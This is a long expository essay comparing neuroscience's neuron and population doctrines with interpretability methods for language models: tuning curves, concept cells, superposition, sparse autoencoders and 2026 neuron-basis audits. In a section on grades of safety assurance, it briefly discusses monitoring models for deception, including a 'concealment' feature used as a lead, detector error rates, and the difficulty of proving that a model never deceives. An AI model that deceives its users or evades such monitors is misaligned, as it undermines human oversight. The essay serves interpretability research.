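# Population-level and circuit-level interpretability of AI models, compared through the history of systems neuroscience

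## Two ways to explain a network, in brains and in language models

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Systems neuroscience studies how nerve cells work together to produce perception, thought and movement. Both fields deal with networks of many simple elements, and researchers in both disagree about whether a good explanation should describe single elements, the connections between particular elements, or the joint activity of thousands of elements at once. Neuroscientists have argued about this for decades. The argument is newer for AI models, and it matters in practice because developers and regulators want assurance that a model will do no harm in untested situations. How much assurance researchers can offer depends partly on the kind of explanation they have.

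### The neuron doctrine and the population view

The older position in neuroscience is the neuron doctrine, which holds that the individual nerve cell, or neuron, is the unit of both structure and function in the nervous system. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal made the case for the structural claim in the late 1880s. Using a silver stain that the Italian Camillo Golgi had invented, he saw separate cells where Golgi saw one continuous mesh of fibres. The two shared the Nobel Prize in 1906. *The butterfly and the loom* (Douglas and Martin, 2007) quotes an eyewitness who called it a prize for "two mutually exclusive discoveries". Decades later, electron microscopes confirmed Cajal's view by showing the gaps between the cells.

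The functional half came from the English physiologist Charles Sherrington, who in 1897 coined the word "synapse" for the junction between two neurons. Sherrington held that a neuron combines the excitation and inhibition it receives from other neurons, and he explained reflexes by chains of neurons ending on a muscle. He also introduced the term "receptive field", which at first meant the area of skin where a touch could set off a scratch reflex. Once experimenters could record from single nerve fibres, the term came to mean the feature of the world that makes a neuron fire. For example, some cells in the frog's retina fire for small moving spots, and physiologists nicknamed them bug detectors. In *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, Yuste (2015) links the doctrine's success to its instruments. Golgi's stain shows isolated cells and the microelectrode records one cell at a time,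 so researchers who used them came to think in terms of single cells.

In 1972 the British vision scientist Horace Barlow condensed this way of thinking into five propositions, which he called dogmas. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, a web page on his work, reproduces them. In paraphrase:

1. To understand nervous function, study the interactions between cells, and nothing coarser or finer, because behaviour depends on how those interactions fit together.
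2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as they can.
3. Experience and development match each sensory neuron to a pattern that recurs in the stimulation.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as what a word names.
5. Rapid firing in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its feature is present.

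The fourth and fifth dogmas treat single neurons as a vocabulary. The first is about interactions, and its longer form makes a bolder claim, that describing what one cell passes on to others and how it responds to them gives "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". The vision theorist David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors the cells' activity, but objected that the dogma leaves out what the cells are computing and why.

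A rival view, that neurons work in groups, developed alongside the single-cell approach. In the 1940s Donald Hebb proposed that assemblies of cells act as units, and in the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues decoded the direction of an arm movement from the combined activity of many motor neurons. The single-cell approach was particularly hard to apply to the motor system. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* recounts that motor neurons seemed tuned both to the path and speed of a movement and to muscle force, and that the correlation between a cell's firing and the movement shifted over time. Yuste doubts even the strongest evidence for the single-cell view, the cells that respond to the face of one particular person. An experimenter who samples one neuron at a time, in an area with hundreds of thousands or millions of them, would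 need extraordinary luck to find the only cell for that face. More probably, a large population codes for each face and the electrode records one of its cells.

Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, define the population doctrine as the belief that the population, rather than the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. Its basic tool is the state space, which has one axis for each neuron's firing rate. If three neurons fire 5, 0 and 12 times a second, the population is at the point (5, 0, 12), and as the rates change, the point traces a path. A thousand neurons require a thousand axes, but their firing rates tend to rise and fall together, so the point usually stays on a curve or surface with far fewer dimensions, called the manifold.

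Some facts show up only in this picture. In the inferotemporal cortex, which handles object recognition, the direction from the origin to the population's point indicates which object the animal is seeing. Ebitz and Hayden describe a study by Jaegle and colleagues in which the point's distance from the origin predicts how well the animal will later remember the object. This distance depends on the activity of all the recorded cells, including those that prefer other objects, and Ebitz and Hayden think a single-cell physiologist would probably never have pooled their activity.

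### Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian explanations

Since 2021 the two positions have been called the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views. On the Sherringtonian view, nodes and their connections explain cognition. Each neuron transforms the signals that reach it and passes the result to particular other neurons, and a diagram of those steps is the explanation. The Hopfieldian view is named after the physicist John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s that a network of simple units can store memories in its collective state. On this view, a representational space explains cognition, and different regions of the space stand for different contents. Thinking is movement within such a space, or a transformation of one space into another.

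Both sides can describe the same experiment. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some fraction of which drift together to the left or right, and reports the direction by moving its eyes. The Sherringtonian explanation describes what each type of cell does. Neurons in a visual area called MT fire for motion in a preferred direction. Neurons in a parietal area, LIP, add up the difference between left-preferring and right-preferring MT cells over time, and when the total reaches a threshold, the eyes move. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) reports that a model built this way predicted the animals' decisions, their reaction times and the neural activity. The Hopfieldian explanation focuses on the population because many LIP neurons don't show this accumulation individually, though it appears when their activity is combined. In prefrontal recordings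 from a similar task, the point representing the population's activity moves along one axis with the strength of the motion and along another with the choice, and Hopfieldians treat that path as the explanation.

Both sides accept that single cells and populations play a part, but they disagree about the order of explanation. For Hopfieldians, the representational space is the direct explanation and the wiring explains the space, just as the speed of a ball explains why a window broke and the throw explains the speed. Sherringtonians start with the wiring and regard the space as one of its consequences.

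Supporters of the Hopfieldian view argue that it applies more widely, because any system of nodes and connections also traces a path through a state space, while some systems may have no useful node-by-node description. They also argue that single nodes are poorly suited to carrying meaning. If single nodes carry all the content, a wave that means hello and a wave that means help need separate pathways, as does every further meaning, and the network soon needs too many. The thought that snow is white needs either its own node or separate nodes for "snow", "white" and "is", and in the second case nothing in the network carries the whole thought. Supporters can also cite recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex during a memory task, which varied in fewer independent ways on trials where the animal made an error. The number of independent ways is a property of the population, not of any single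 cell.

These arguments vary in strength. A vocabulary that fits every possible system rules nothing out, so it can't provide a guarantee. The argument from meaning works against nodes that each carry a complete content, but Hopfieldians concede that a circuit explanation can include codes spread over many neurons, as long as each neuron has a definite role. In the error trials, the experimenters estimated the number of dimensions by counting how many groupings of the task conditions a simple classifier could learn from the recordings. Ebitz and Hayden point out that classifiers also fail when activity is noisier but has the same number of dimensions, as may happen on some errors. Hopfieldians also allow that the older style of explanation may suit the spinal cord and brainstem, and limit their claim to flexible cognition.

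van Bree gives the main reply. A mechanism consists of parts whose organised interactions produce the thing to be explained, and a path through state space names no parts. On the strong version of the population view, such paths are complete explanations and nobody need look for the parts, and this van Bree rejects. On the weak version they are compact summaries of many interacting parts and a good guide to finding them, which van Bree accepts. He also warns against taking predictive success for understanding: a speedometer needle predicts a car's speed very well and does nothing to move the car. The matter is still open among neuroscientists. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* calls the insight that manifolds can give into a circuit's computations a contentious question, and The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay in their defence, calls the choice between neurons and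 manifolds a false dichotomy. For safety purposes van Bree's distinction has a plain consequence. A summary stays accurate only while the machinery beneath it goes on working as it did when someone measured it.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands of entries long. This vector is the beginning of the residual stream at that token's position. The model then applies a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

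new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, transforms part of the stream at each, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. One well-known kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. This helps the model complete a name that has already appeared in full.

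The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It contains many units, and the activation of unit *i* is

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the stream, wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers fixed in training, and φ is a simple function that pushes negative values to zero or close to it. The unit then adds aᵢ times another fixed vector, vᵢ, to the stream. So each unit responds to one direction in the stream and writes along another. These units are the nearest thing a language model has to neurons. An attention head has no obvious counterpart in the brain. The separate entries of the residual stream are hardly units at all, since one could in principle rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

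Researchers who have a copy of a model can read every weight and activation and rerun the same input as often as they like, but no neuroscientist has had this much access to a mammal's brain.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

In 2020 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and colleagues proposed studying artificial networks as an anatomist would, tracing every neuron and its connections even if it took thousands of hours. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what the two fields have borrowed from each other, likens this programme to connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring. Researchers pursuing it soon found polysemantic units, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Labelling a unit "the unit for legal language" is of little use if it also responds to recipes.

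The leading hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two units can represent three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each unit contributes to more than one arrow, so each is polysemantic. When one feature is present alone, measuring along its arrow gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When two features are present together, they partly cancel, and each measures 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Real layers have thousands of units, which leaves room for a vast number of directions almost at right angles, with much less interference between any two. Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds for MLP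 units.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering such directions. Researchers record a model's activations on a great deal of text and train a second network to rewrite each activation vector x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The d's are directions in a learned dictionary, usually much larger than the number of units, and the f's say how strongly each direction is present. In the basic version, training minimises

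‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Together, the terms are close to Barlow's second dogma written as an equation. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the passages where it is active.

Many of the resulting features are easier for people to understand than single units are. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that these features are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. A clear label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with that feature rather than with some other mixture of the same activity.

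### Three accounts

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) draw a rough parallel between the neuroscientists' division and interpretability. They describe mechanistic interpretability, which traces circuits, as working from the bottom up, and they connect representation engineering, which locates and edits a model's representations of concepts, with the Hopfieldian view. The objects researchers work with are harder to sort. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction across many units, which makes it a population object. Yet *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such features as a vocabulary on which circuits operate, and recent circuit diagrams use them as nodes, where a Sherringtonian would draw a neuron.

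"Circuit" also means different things in the two fields. In a brain it usually refers to cells joined by synapses, which remain in place when the animal switches tasks. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a shared stream that every later layer reads, so almost every component connects to almost every later one. A circuit in a transformer is the subset of components and connections that account for one behaviour. Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity are related but distinct. In the strict sense, a neuron has mixed selectivity if its response to a combination of variables differs from the sum of its responses to each. A polysemantic unit only has to respond to several unrelated things.

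It is safer to classify an explanation by its claim than by the object it mentions. A single-unit account is a claim about what one unit represents, for instance that a certain MLP unit is active on French text. A circuit account identifies components and the connections through which they act. The usual example comes from Wang and colleagues, who in 2023 described a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". A population account describes the joint activity of many units as a position, a direction or a path. Motor researchers give this kind of account when they report that activity rotates through state space during a reach. The claim that a direction is active when the text mentions a bridge is also a population account. Showing that this direction strengthens another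 one four layers later, through identified weights, would make it a circuit account whose nodes are populations.

### From observation to mechanism

With either kind of explanation, researchers have to get from a measurement to a claim about how the network works. Hu and colleagues argue that neuroscientists learned over decades to split this step into separate questions, and that interpretability researchers have been going through a similar history. Every answer depends on how researchers measure. For example, activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another, and the result can change with how the experimenter corrupts the input and which score they use to judge the effect. The choice of level, such as single units or whole populations, is also a hypothesis. Task information in monkeys' prefrontal cortex remained readable after researchers excluded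 the individually selective neurons, so a study of those neurons alone would have missed the information in the rest. But experimenters have also changed what image models do by manipulating single interpretable units.

A network can represent information that it does not use. Researchers can decode the category of a picture from activity across much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. In 1941, Sherrington made a related objection to calling nerve impulses messages or even signals, because "there is nothing to read signals any more than messages" (quoted in Douglas and Martin).

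An intervention can show that a component affects behavior without showing what the component does. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so it exaggerates the region's own role. In language models, an intervention can instead understate a component's role, because after researchers switch off an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

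An explanation also has to show how the roles of different parts fit together. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice that plan a movement and remember the plan through a delay. Silencing the relevant area in one hemisphere disrupted its activity, which quickly recovered once the silencing stopped. When both hemispheres were silenced, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. It took both experiments to show that each hemisphere can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

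Researchers should test what stays the same when conditions change, and revise their level of explanation to fit the results. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts learn different individual features, but the subspaces those features occupy recur. The evidence on circuits is mixed. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) cites work that found similar circuits in several language models, and other work that found different circuits in models with different starting points.

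Hu and colleagues present all this as a logic of inference but do not test whether explanations that satisfy it predict better. It still reveals a common shortcut, which is finding a readable direction in a model and claiming to have found the mechanism.

### Four grades of assurance

A safety guarantee is a statement that a model will not behave in some harmful way, for a stated range of inputs and with a stated strength of support. Evidence from inside a model can support such a guarantee at four levels.

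The lowest is a useful lead. For example, when a feature labelled "concealment" becomes active on certain transcripts, an investigator reads those first. The label may be wrong more often than right, in which case the investigator loses some time. The lead doesn't yet show how the model behaves elsewhere.

A detector is more useful once someone has run it on cases with known answers and counted its misses and false alarms. The resulting error rates apply to inputs like those in the test, and what they mean in practice depends on how rare the harm is. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches every such conversation but also flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about a hundred false alarms for each real case. A detector can also work without anyone knowing why, but then nobody can predict when it will stop working.

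At the third grade, researchers use their explanation to correctly predict what the model will do under conditions unlike those in which they developed it. *Trading places* similarly describes causal explanation as prediction that still holds once accidental correlations are gone. Many explanations fail this test. For example, the circuit for "Mary and John" breaks down under small changes of syntax, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). Even a successful test covers only a sample of conditions, and it is stronger evidence when those conditions are more numerous and differ more from the original ones.

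A proof shows from the weights, without sampling, that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that an adversary picks. Someone must first write the property in mathematical form, which is easy for "the output never exceeds 10" and very hard for "the model never deceives its user". A proof of a narrow property over short inputs gives a strong guarantee but covers little, so it may protect people less than a mediocre detector for the behaviour they fear.

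## Studying one neuron at a time

The simplest way to study a network is to pick one neuron, find out what makes it fire, and move on to the next. Physiologists worked this way for most of the twentieth century. Interpretability researchers began the same way, mostly gave it up in the early 2020s, and several took it up again in late 2026.

### Tuning curves

The basic measurement is the tuning curve, a graph of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. Many cells in the visual cortex prefer a bar of light at a particular angle, and their curves are roughly bell-shaped:

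r(θ) = b + A · exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle of the bar, θ₀ is the angle the cell prefers, b is the firing rate without a suitable stimulus, A is the height of the bell and σ sets its width. Suppose b is 2 spikes a second, A is 40, θ₀ is 90° and σ is 20°. The cell then fires 42 times a second for a vertical bar and about 26 times for a bar tilted 20° to either side. A tuning curve is much better for predicting a cell's response than for working out what the stimulus was. Someone who saw only the rate of 26 couldn't tell which way the bar was tilted, or whether it was vertical but faint, because contrast changes the rate too.

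David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered these cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of anaesthetised cats and described them in papers of 1959 and 1962. Small spots of light, which drive cells in the retina well, had little effect in V1, but a bar or edge at the right angle could make a cell fire vigorously. Hubel and Wiesel used the weak responses to spots to map where light excited or inhibited each of the cells they called simple, and the map predicted which bar would work best. Complex cells fired for a bar at the right angle almost anywhere in the receptive field, and a map made with spots predicted little about their responses.

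Hubel and Wiesel also used these recordings to propose how the cells were wired. They suggested that a simple cell receives input from a row of cells in the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, whose receptive fields lie along a line, and that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle. In 1995 Clay Reid and José-Manuel Alonso tested the first step directly by recording from thalamic and cortical cells at the same time. They found that a thalamic cell tended to drive a simple cell when its receptive field fell on a matching zone of the simple cell's receptive field. A year later David Ferster and colleagues cooled a cat's cortex until most of it fell silent, and found that the input still reaching simple cells from the thalamus was tuned to the angle of the stimulus. This is among the most successful single-unit accounts, because descriptions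 of individual cells led to a correct hypothesis about a circuit decades before anyone could test it directly.

### Concept cells

The best-known single-cell recordings come from people. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobes, a region essential for forming memories, of eight patients with epilepsy to find where their seizures began. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues used the electrodes to record while the patients looked at pictures on a laptop, and published the results in 2005 as *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. In a screening session, they showed each patient around 90 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. They noted which pictures made a neuron fire more than five standard deviations above its resting level. In a later session, they showed three to eight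 different views of each person or thing that had triggered this response.

They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small clusters of cells that the electrode couldn't tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to a particular person or thing across different views. One cell in the hippocampus fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for 80 others, including pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name. The description "fires for Halle Berry" therefore predicted the cell's response even to her written name, which looks nothing like a face.

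The data don't support the conclusion that the brain keeps one cell for each concept. Of the 51 signals, 21 came from clusters, so more than one cell may have contributed to each of those. The number of pictures was also small. If a person can recognise 20,000 things, a cell that responds to one in 200 of them responds to 100 things. In a test with 90 unrelated pictures, such a cell will often respond to none, and an experimenter will pass over it. Of such cells that do respond, about four in five will respond to exactly one picture, and each will look like a cell for that one thing.

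In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga, made this calculation more carefully. They estimated that a typical cell responds to about half a percent of stimuli, based on how often cells responded and how often two cells responded to the same picture. The region has roughly a billion neurons, so a single picture would activate about five million. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them. Both figures are rough, and they assume that the pictures are a fair sample of what the patient knows, which is not true of pictures chosen after an interview.

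The extra responses also followed a pattern. The Aniston cell fired for Lisa Kudrow too, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. In 2016 Emanuela De Falco and colleagues found that when one of these cells responded to several people or places, the patient tended to associate them with one another. A short label for such a cell therefore correctly names what it responds to most strongly but leaves out the other things it responds to.

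### Selecting cells that respond

The 2005 study reported that 861 of its 993 signals responded to nothing on the screen. Much of the older literature omits unresponsive cells, because an experimenter would lower an electrode while showing bars or spots, stop on hearing a cell respond, and measure that cell.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field set out the consequences in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). Electrodes placed outside cells most easily detect large cells and cells that fire often. Yet the brain's energy supply can sustain an average of less than one spike per second per neuron, well below the rates in most published recordings, so a large part of the population must be nearly silent and mostly unrecorded. The stimuli added another bias, because bars and gratings suited the theory that cells detect bars and gratings. Models fitted to such responses explained less than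 half of the variation in firing when animals viewed natural scenes. Olshausen and Field multiplied the share of cells studied by the share of those cells' behaviour explained, and estimated that researchers understood 10 to 20% of how V1 works in ordinary conditions.

Later surveys supported this worry. In 2020 Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute reported on nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 243 mice. They recorded activity with a fluorescent signal, which shows cells that an experimenter with an electrode might miss, and gave every mouse the same large set of stimuli. When they sorted the neurons by which stimuli produced reliable responses, the largest class responded reliably to none of them. Some of these neurons may respond only to stimuli outside the set. Others may respond to combinations of variables (mixed selectivity), which a tuning curve for one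 variable hides by averaging over the others.

Researchers who study AI models can read every unit, so they don't have to sample, as neuroscientists do with cells. But they still choose which inputs to give the model and which responses to count.

### Early studies of artificial units

Inception v1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014, was a standard test subject in early interpretability research. Many of its units responded to a single recognizable feature, such as curves, dog heads or car wheels. However, one unit in a late layer responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah and colleagues described it as polysemantic in 2020, and it became the standard example of such a unit.

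By then there was also doubt about the units that did have plain meanings. Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind asked in 2018 whether selective units matter more to a network than unselective ones. For each unit in an image classifier they computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class of image and μ_rest is its mean on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then removed units one by one and measured the loss of accuracy. Selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to importance, and Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty to the same effect.

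Part of the result may come from using overall accuracy as the score. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points if the only effect were to destroy the network's ability to recognise one class. Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy class by class later in 2018 and found that removing one unit could sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for someone worried about one rare and harmful behaviour.

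Researchers usually work out what a unit stands for by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early Google language model, with several collections of text. A unit's top sentences usually had an obvious theme within one collection, but a different theme in another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that coherent patterns also turned up for random directions about as often as for trained units. This is weaker evidence against MLP units than it looks, because the "neurons" tested were entries of BERT's residual stream. Those entries have no special standing in the model, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than random directions. But the result did show that the method finds themes whether or not a unit stands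 for anything.

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions with a standard analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) collects cases in which probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. To support an explanation of a unit, researchers need to compare it with what the same method produces for something that should have no explanation, such as a random direction or an untrained network.

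Two projects in 2023 seemed to show that most individual units in language models can't be interpreted. At OpenAI, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages marked with a unit's activations, write a short description of the unit, and then predict its activations on further passages from the description alone. They scored each description by how well the predicted activations matched the real ones. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of the units were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of units in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median unit scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. One unit in that model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

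Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered superposition as an explanation for polysemantic units, arguing in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks need not give each feature its own neuron. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to recover the features. But the inference from polysemantic units to superposition was weaker than its popularity suggested. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, and the features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the units' axes. Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the features don't overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives this kind of rotation as one alternative explanation, and notes that polysemantic units also arise in models with capacity to spare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that dictionary methods such as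 sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so their success doesn't confirm the hypothesis either.

### The return to units in 2026

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit described using MLP units can be as sparse as one described using sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 units were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. This removed one reason for replacing units with such features, though it didn't show what each unit meant.

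In an essay published in October, Cammarata went much further, arguing that the field misread its founding examples. Cammarata argues that the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The other example was a circuit in Inception v1 that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog units. They thought the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity so that later units could retrieve it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

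The essay's best evidence comes from changing the model's architecture. Almost none of the units in Inception v1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but added improvements that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He now counts 99 to 100% of the units in that layer as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser units, with one unit for cars in general where a larger network had separate units for many kinds of car. If superposition were the reason the original units were hard to interpret, one would expect units in smaller networks to combine more unrelated things instead.

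This test can distinguish between the two hypotheses because they predict different things. However, it covers only one family of image classifiers, and a classifier with 1,000 categories has far less to represent than a language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggests the opposite conclusion for text. It describes a language model built so that only a few units in each MLP are active at once. Most of its units are easy to label, and the paper uses them to trace how compression makes units polysemantic.

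For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The thing it counts needs some explanation. The MLP units in most recent models multiply two numbers together:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

The first factor acts as a gate. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings very negative ones close to zero, so the unit activates strongly only when the gate is open. The second factor can have either sign, so a strong activation can be positive or negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and audits the two separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

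The 1.7% and 90% figures don't measure the same thing. The 90% comes from a newer model, better tools and a looser criterion, and it counts each unit's positive and negative poles separately. A unit whose positive pole stands for one thing and whose negative pole stands for something unrelated would have counted as polysemantic in 2023, but it contributes two clean poles to the audit. Cammarata warns against relying on the percentages and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

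Reactions to the essay were mixed. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the field.

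### Measuring units instead of judging them

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study published on 10 November, partly addresses the "hunch" with defined measurements. Cammarata is a co-author, and the whole team works at Goodfire, an AI company that specialises in interpretability. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

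They first tested how many activations matter by switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts at each token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9% compared with the intact model. They conclude that most of a unit's influence comes from its most extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues also took many occasions on which a unit fired strongly and traced which earlier components had driven it and which later ones used its output. They then grouped the occasions whose traced circuits were similar and called each group a mode. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the unit plays the same part in both. Most units had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The researchers accept that some units are genuinely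 polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also examined random directions as a baseline, a comparison that the BERT units had failed.

Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each unit and tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the unit would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages where the unit fired from random text, which is an easy distinction. The description "mentions Colorado" separates passages about Colorado from random text very well, but "mentions the American West" would do nearly as well, and so would several other descriptions that differ on passages related to Colorado but not about it.

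Simulation is harder. A model predicted the unit's activation on each token from the description alone, and the researchers measured how well these predictions could replace the real activations where the unit fires strongly. On their scale, 0% means that the replacement repairs none of the damage from switching the unit off, and 100% means that it repairs as much as any such replacement could. The simulated activations scored 73%. So if switching off a unit did 10 points of damage and the best possible replacement would undo 8 of them, the simulated activations would undo about 5.8.

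The agents also wrote new texts designed to activate a unit, and some of these made it fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Of all the results, this one is the closest to the successful predictions in neuroscience, because the description led the agents to a case outside the data it came from. But this result doesn't establish how the unit responds to other inputs. A description may be right about the inputs that excite a unit most and still miss a second kind that excites it somewhat less.

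Another approach starts from a unit's effect on the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine three reasons researchers had abandoned units. They translate the fixed vector that a unit adds to the residual stream into the words it makes more likely.

The first of the three objections is that a unit fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap reply that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The second objection is that a concept's representation seems to change from layer to layer. They moved units' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The third objection is that facts are spread over many units. They agree, but find that the units involved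 mostly stand for things related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they go on to use units for detection, steering and auditing.

The test covers only what a unit contributes "at the same moment", so a unit that responds to cats in one input and cars in another passes. The 1% therefore can't be compared with Cammarata's 2 to 4%, and it doesn't contradict the old observation that units respond to several things. It means that context usually determines which meaning a unit contributes.

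### One concept or several

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows that whether a unit seems to do one thing or several can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or its output. A unit in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both when the model is asked about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The unit's inputs mix computer crime with scripture, but its effect on the output is the same simple one in both cases. The automatic description of the unit, generated from its inputs, doesn't mention John.

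Both descriptions are accurate, and they suit different purposes. An engineer who wants to know why the model wrote "John" needs the description of the neuron's output. Someone building a monitor for password cracking needs the description of its inputs, because a monitor based on this neuron would also flag Bible study.

Cammarata accepts that the share of units with one job depends on what counts as one thing, but argues that the better question is why several things share a unit. He suggests that a unit starts by detecting one thing and then branches out to related things, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The associations of the concept cells look similar, as do those of a unit for Donald Trump that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected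 with him.

This explanation could fit almost anything. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is reasonable, but the two have nothing in common. A patient person can often find a chain between two random topics, and a language model can do it faster. Testing the explanation requires checking whether the offshoots appear in the predicted order during training, which Cammarata says is now easy to do. If the V-shape explanation is right, the cat-and-car unit should respond to other V shapes in the same position, and respond less to cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V. The 90% figure needs a baseline. The same auditors should also judge poles whose top passages someone has secretly swapped with those of other poles, and the score on real poles is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the score on the swapped ones.

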